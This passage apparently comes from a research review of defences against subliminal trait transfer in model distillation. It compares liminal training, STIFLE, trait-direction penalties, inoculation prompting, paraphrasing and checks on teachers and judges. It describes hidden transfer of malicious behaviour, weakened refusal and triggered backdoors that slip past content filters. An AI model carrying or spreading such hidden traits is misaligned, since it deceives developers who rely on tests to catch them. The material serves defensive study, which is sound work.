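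Preventing a student from picking up a trait seems to work better than removing it afterwards. In another test, the teacher solved mathematics problems in French, and the team measured how often a student replied in French to English questions. Averaged over training, the share was 74.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 5.5% with liminal training, the same as before training. When the team applied the penalty only in the last pass, the share was 39.1%, and mathematics accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 51.8% for liminal training.

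The penalty requires running the original model on every training example, which takes extra time and memory. The team tried to study misalignment but could not reliably make it transfer, so there is no evidence yet that the defence protects refusal. The defence would also hinder a company that wanted refusal to transfer. If the student starts with weakened refusal, holding it close to its starting behaviour could preserve the weakness.

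Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, try to identify the hidden trait. Liminal training does not require knowing the trait, although they say that all existing defences do. Their method, STIFLE, fine-tunes the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compares the weight changes. The trait should change the weights in much the same way each time, while the effects of learning skills should vary between tasks.

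Suppose the weight changes have just two entries, one for the trait and one for skill, and three datasets produce (0.9, 5), (1.0, 2) and (1.1, 5). Their average is (1, 4), which points mostly towards skill. The variances are about 0.0067 and 2. Dividing each average by its variance gives (150, 2), which points almost entirely towards the trait. STIFLE does the same for real weights with

*û* ∝ *S*⁻¹ × (average weight change)

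where *S* is the covariance matrix of the changes. The company can then subtract part of this direction from the student's weight change:

cleaned change = Δ − *α*(Δ·*û*)*û*

With *α* between 0 and 1, this removes some or all of the change along *û*. Much larger values push the model far in the opposite direction. In the experiments, this made the model mention the teacher's animal even when asked about unrelated subjects, which reveals the trait to someone who did not know to test for it.

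Egan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with animal preferences and ten tasks. For each task they could evaluate, some value of *α* up to 1 removed the preference without hurting performance. However, they estimated each direction from nine other fine-tuned models, so the method requires many training runs and varied data from the same teacher. Once the trait is found, someone also has to write a test for it to choose *α*.

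STIFLE finds whatever is most consistent across the weight changes, harmful or not. If the teacher refuses more reliably than the student, the consistent part could be refusal itself, so removing it without inspection would be risky. The team did not test backdoors, which might be harder to find because the behaviour appears only under certain conditions.

### Defences that name the trait

If the company knows which trait it fears, it can restrict training more narrowly. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure how far a student has moved towards a particular trait and penalise it only when it moves too far. To set up the measurement, they compare the probabilities that the original model gives to a fixed set of answers when its system prompt expresses the trait and when it does not. During training, they reduce the shift in those probabilities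 to a single number, *d*, and add the penalty

*λ*[max(0, *d* − upper limit)² + max(0, lower limit − *d*)²]

Between the two limits, the penalty is zero and training proceeds as usual.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training on number sequences from a malicious teacher raised the share of malicious answers from 0% to 29.5%. With the penalty, the share was 6.4%, and accuracy on the number task did not change. A penalty on the whole probability distribution lowered accuracy by roughly 12 points when it reached an equally low rate. This comparison varied the strength of the whole-distribution penalty, so it does not show how liminal training's schedule would perform.

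The penalty also lowered a preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7% in Qwen and from 17.8% to 0.6% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But on Llama it reduced accuracy by about 4 points for each animal preference, including four that had hardly transferred in the first place. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a student might still acquire the trait by changing in ways their measurement misses.

Naming the unwanted trait in the training data takes less work. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) adds a system prompt to each training example instructing the model to show the unwanted behaviour, and users later run the model without that prompt. Because the prompt can account for the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves in general.

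This should work against some forms of subliminal learning. Suppose the teacher is the original model with the prompt "You love owls". If the student trains with the same prompt, it already gives exactly the teacher's probabilities, so on average it has nothing to learn from the teacher's text. This reasoning doesn't apply when the teacher got its trait from fine-tuning, because no prompt is then likely to reproduce the teacher exactly.

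Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by three narrow datasets. They also blocked a backdoor without knowing its trigger, using a prompt that described an assistant that turns malicious when it sees an unusual token. Prompts that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective, so someone still had to suspect a backdoor. They describe their results on subliminal learning only as "signs of life".

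This defence adds only a sentence to each example, but it has side effects. In one experiment on GPT-4.1, a prompt meant to stop the model from learning to answer in Spanish also weakened a habit the team wanted, writing in capitals. Certain system prompts could still bring out misaligned behaviour in the protected models.

### Rewording the data

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) show in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* that faithfully rewording the training text is not enough by itself to remove the signal, which may lie in small choices of wording. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a preference for an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. An automated judge discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. Students trained on the paraphrases of a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 11.1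 points for eagles and 2 to 4 points for the other three animals, and it was not statistically significant for owls.

The preference transferred even through sentences that contradicted it. Students trained on the dolphin-preferring teacher's paraphrases of statements such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies" still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often.

The biased teacher wrote these paraphrases, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a clean model rewrote the teacher's answers. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tested paraphrasing and found it unreliable, but they reworded only the prompts. Rewriting the answers with a clean model is still a plausible defence, though it could not do much for number sequences, which have no alternative wording.

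The table compares the five defences. The results come from different models and tests, so the numbers do not rank them.

| Defence | Must the trait be known? | Main result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early penalty for leaving the original model | No | Rise in animal preference cut from 3.32 to 0.85 points | Running the original model on all examples; up to 7.3 points of accuracy gain |
| Finding the common part of several weight changes | No, but removal needs a test once it is found | Animal preferences removed in one 7B model | Several datasets and training runs |
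| Limiting movement along a trait direction | Yes | Malicious answers cut from 29.5% to 6.4% | Calibration for each trait; 0 to 4 points of accuracy |
| Naming the trait in the training prompt | Yes, at least roughly | Less misalignment; early evidence for subliminal learning | One added sentence; can weaken wanted traits |
| Paraphrasing | No | Preferences survived in the biased teacher's own paraphrases | Rewriting the data |

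### Checking the teacher instead of its text

Filtering can remove dangerous instructions or references to a known trait, but it can't reliably catch a subliminal signal because the text's effect depends on the student's weights.

Testing the teacher directly, as Gisler and colleagues suggest, avoids this problem because a behaviour may be obvious in the teacher even when it is not obvious in the text the teacher writes. In the experiments on weakened refusal, every teacher from degree 2 onwards gave more harmful answers than its student. Any refusal test would have caught the Llama-2 teacher at degree 3, while its harmless answers could have passed a content filter. The clinic company should therefore test its medical model with harmful requests before using it to write training data, even if the data will contain only medical questions.

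A behavioural test can find a hidden behaviour only if it includes the trigger. The French-speaking teachers would have looked normal in any test without female names, and a company can't try every possible trigger. A record of the teacher's origin, including who trained it, on what data and from which base model, can reveal risks that its answers and test scores don't.

The base model is especially important because transfer is usually much stronger between related models. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a Qwen student gave malicious answers 45.2% of the time after training on numbers generated by a malicious Qwen teacher, but at most 0.4% of the time after training on numbers from malicious Llama or Gemma teachers. Choosing a teacher from another family therefore reduces the risk from hidden signals, but it helps less when the text contains visible clues or the student is trained to match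 the teacher's probabilities.

The record should also include models that only score or select data, since a judge can influence a student without writing any of the student's training data. Kim and Choi propose checking a judge before training by having it score a sample of the student's own outputs. They measure whether a suspected preference shows up in the scores, and whether training on the outputs the judge favours would move the student towards that preference. When they tested rude, harsh and persuasive judges, the three combinations with the weakest link between scores and student showed no transfer. In the other nine, the student began to move in the predicted direction. The check requires no training run, but it covers only preferences that someone has thought to name.
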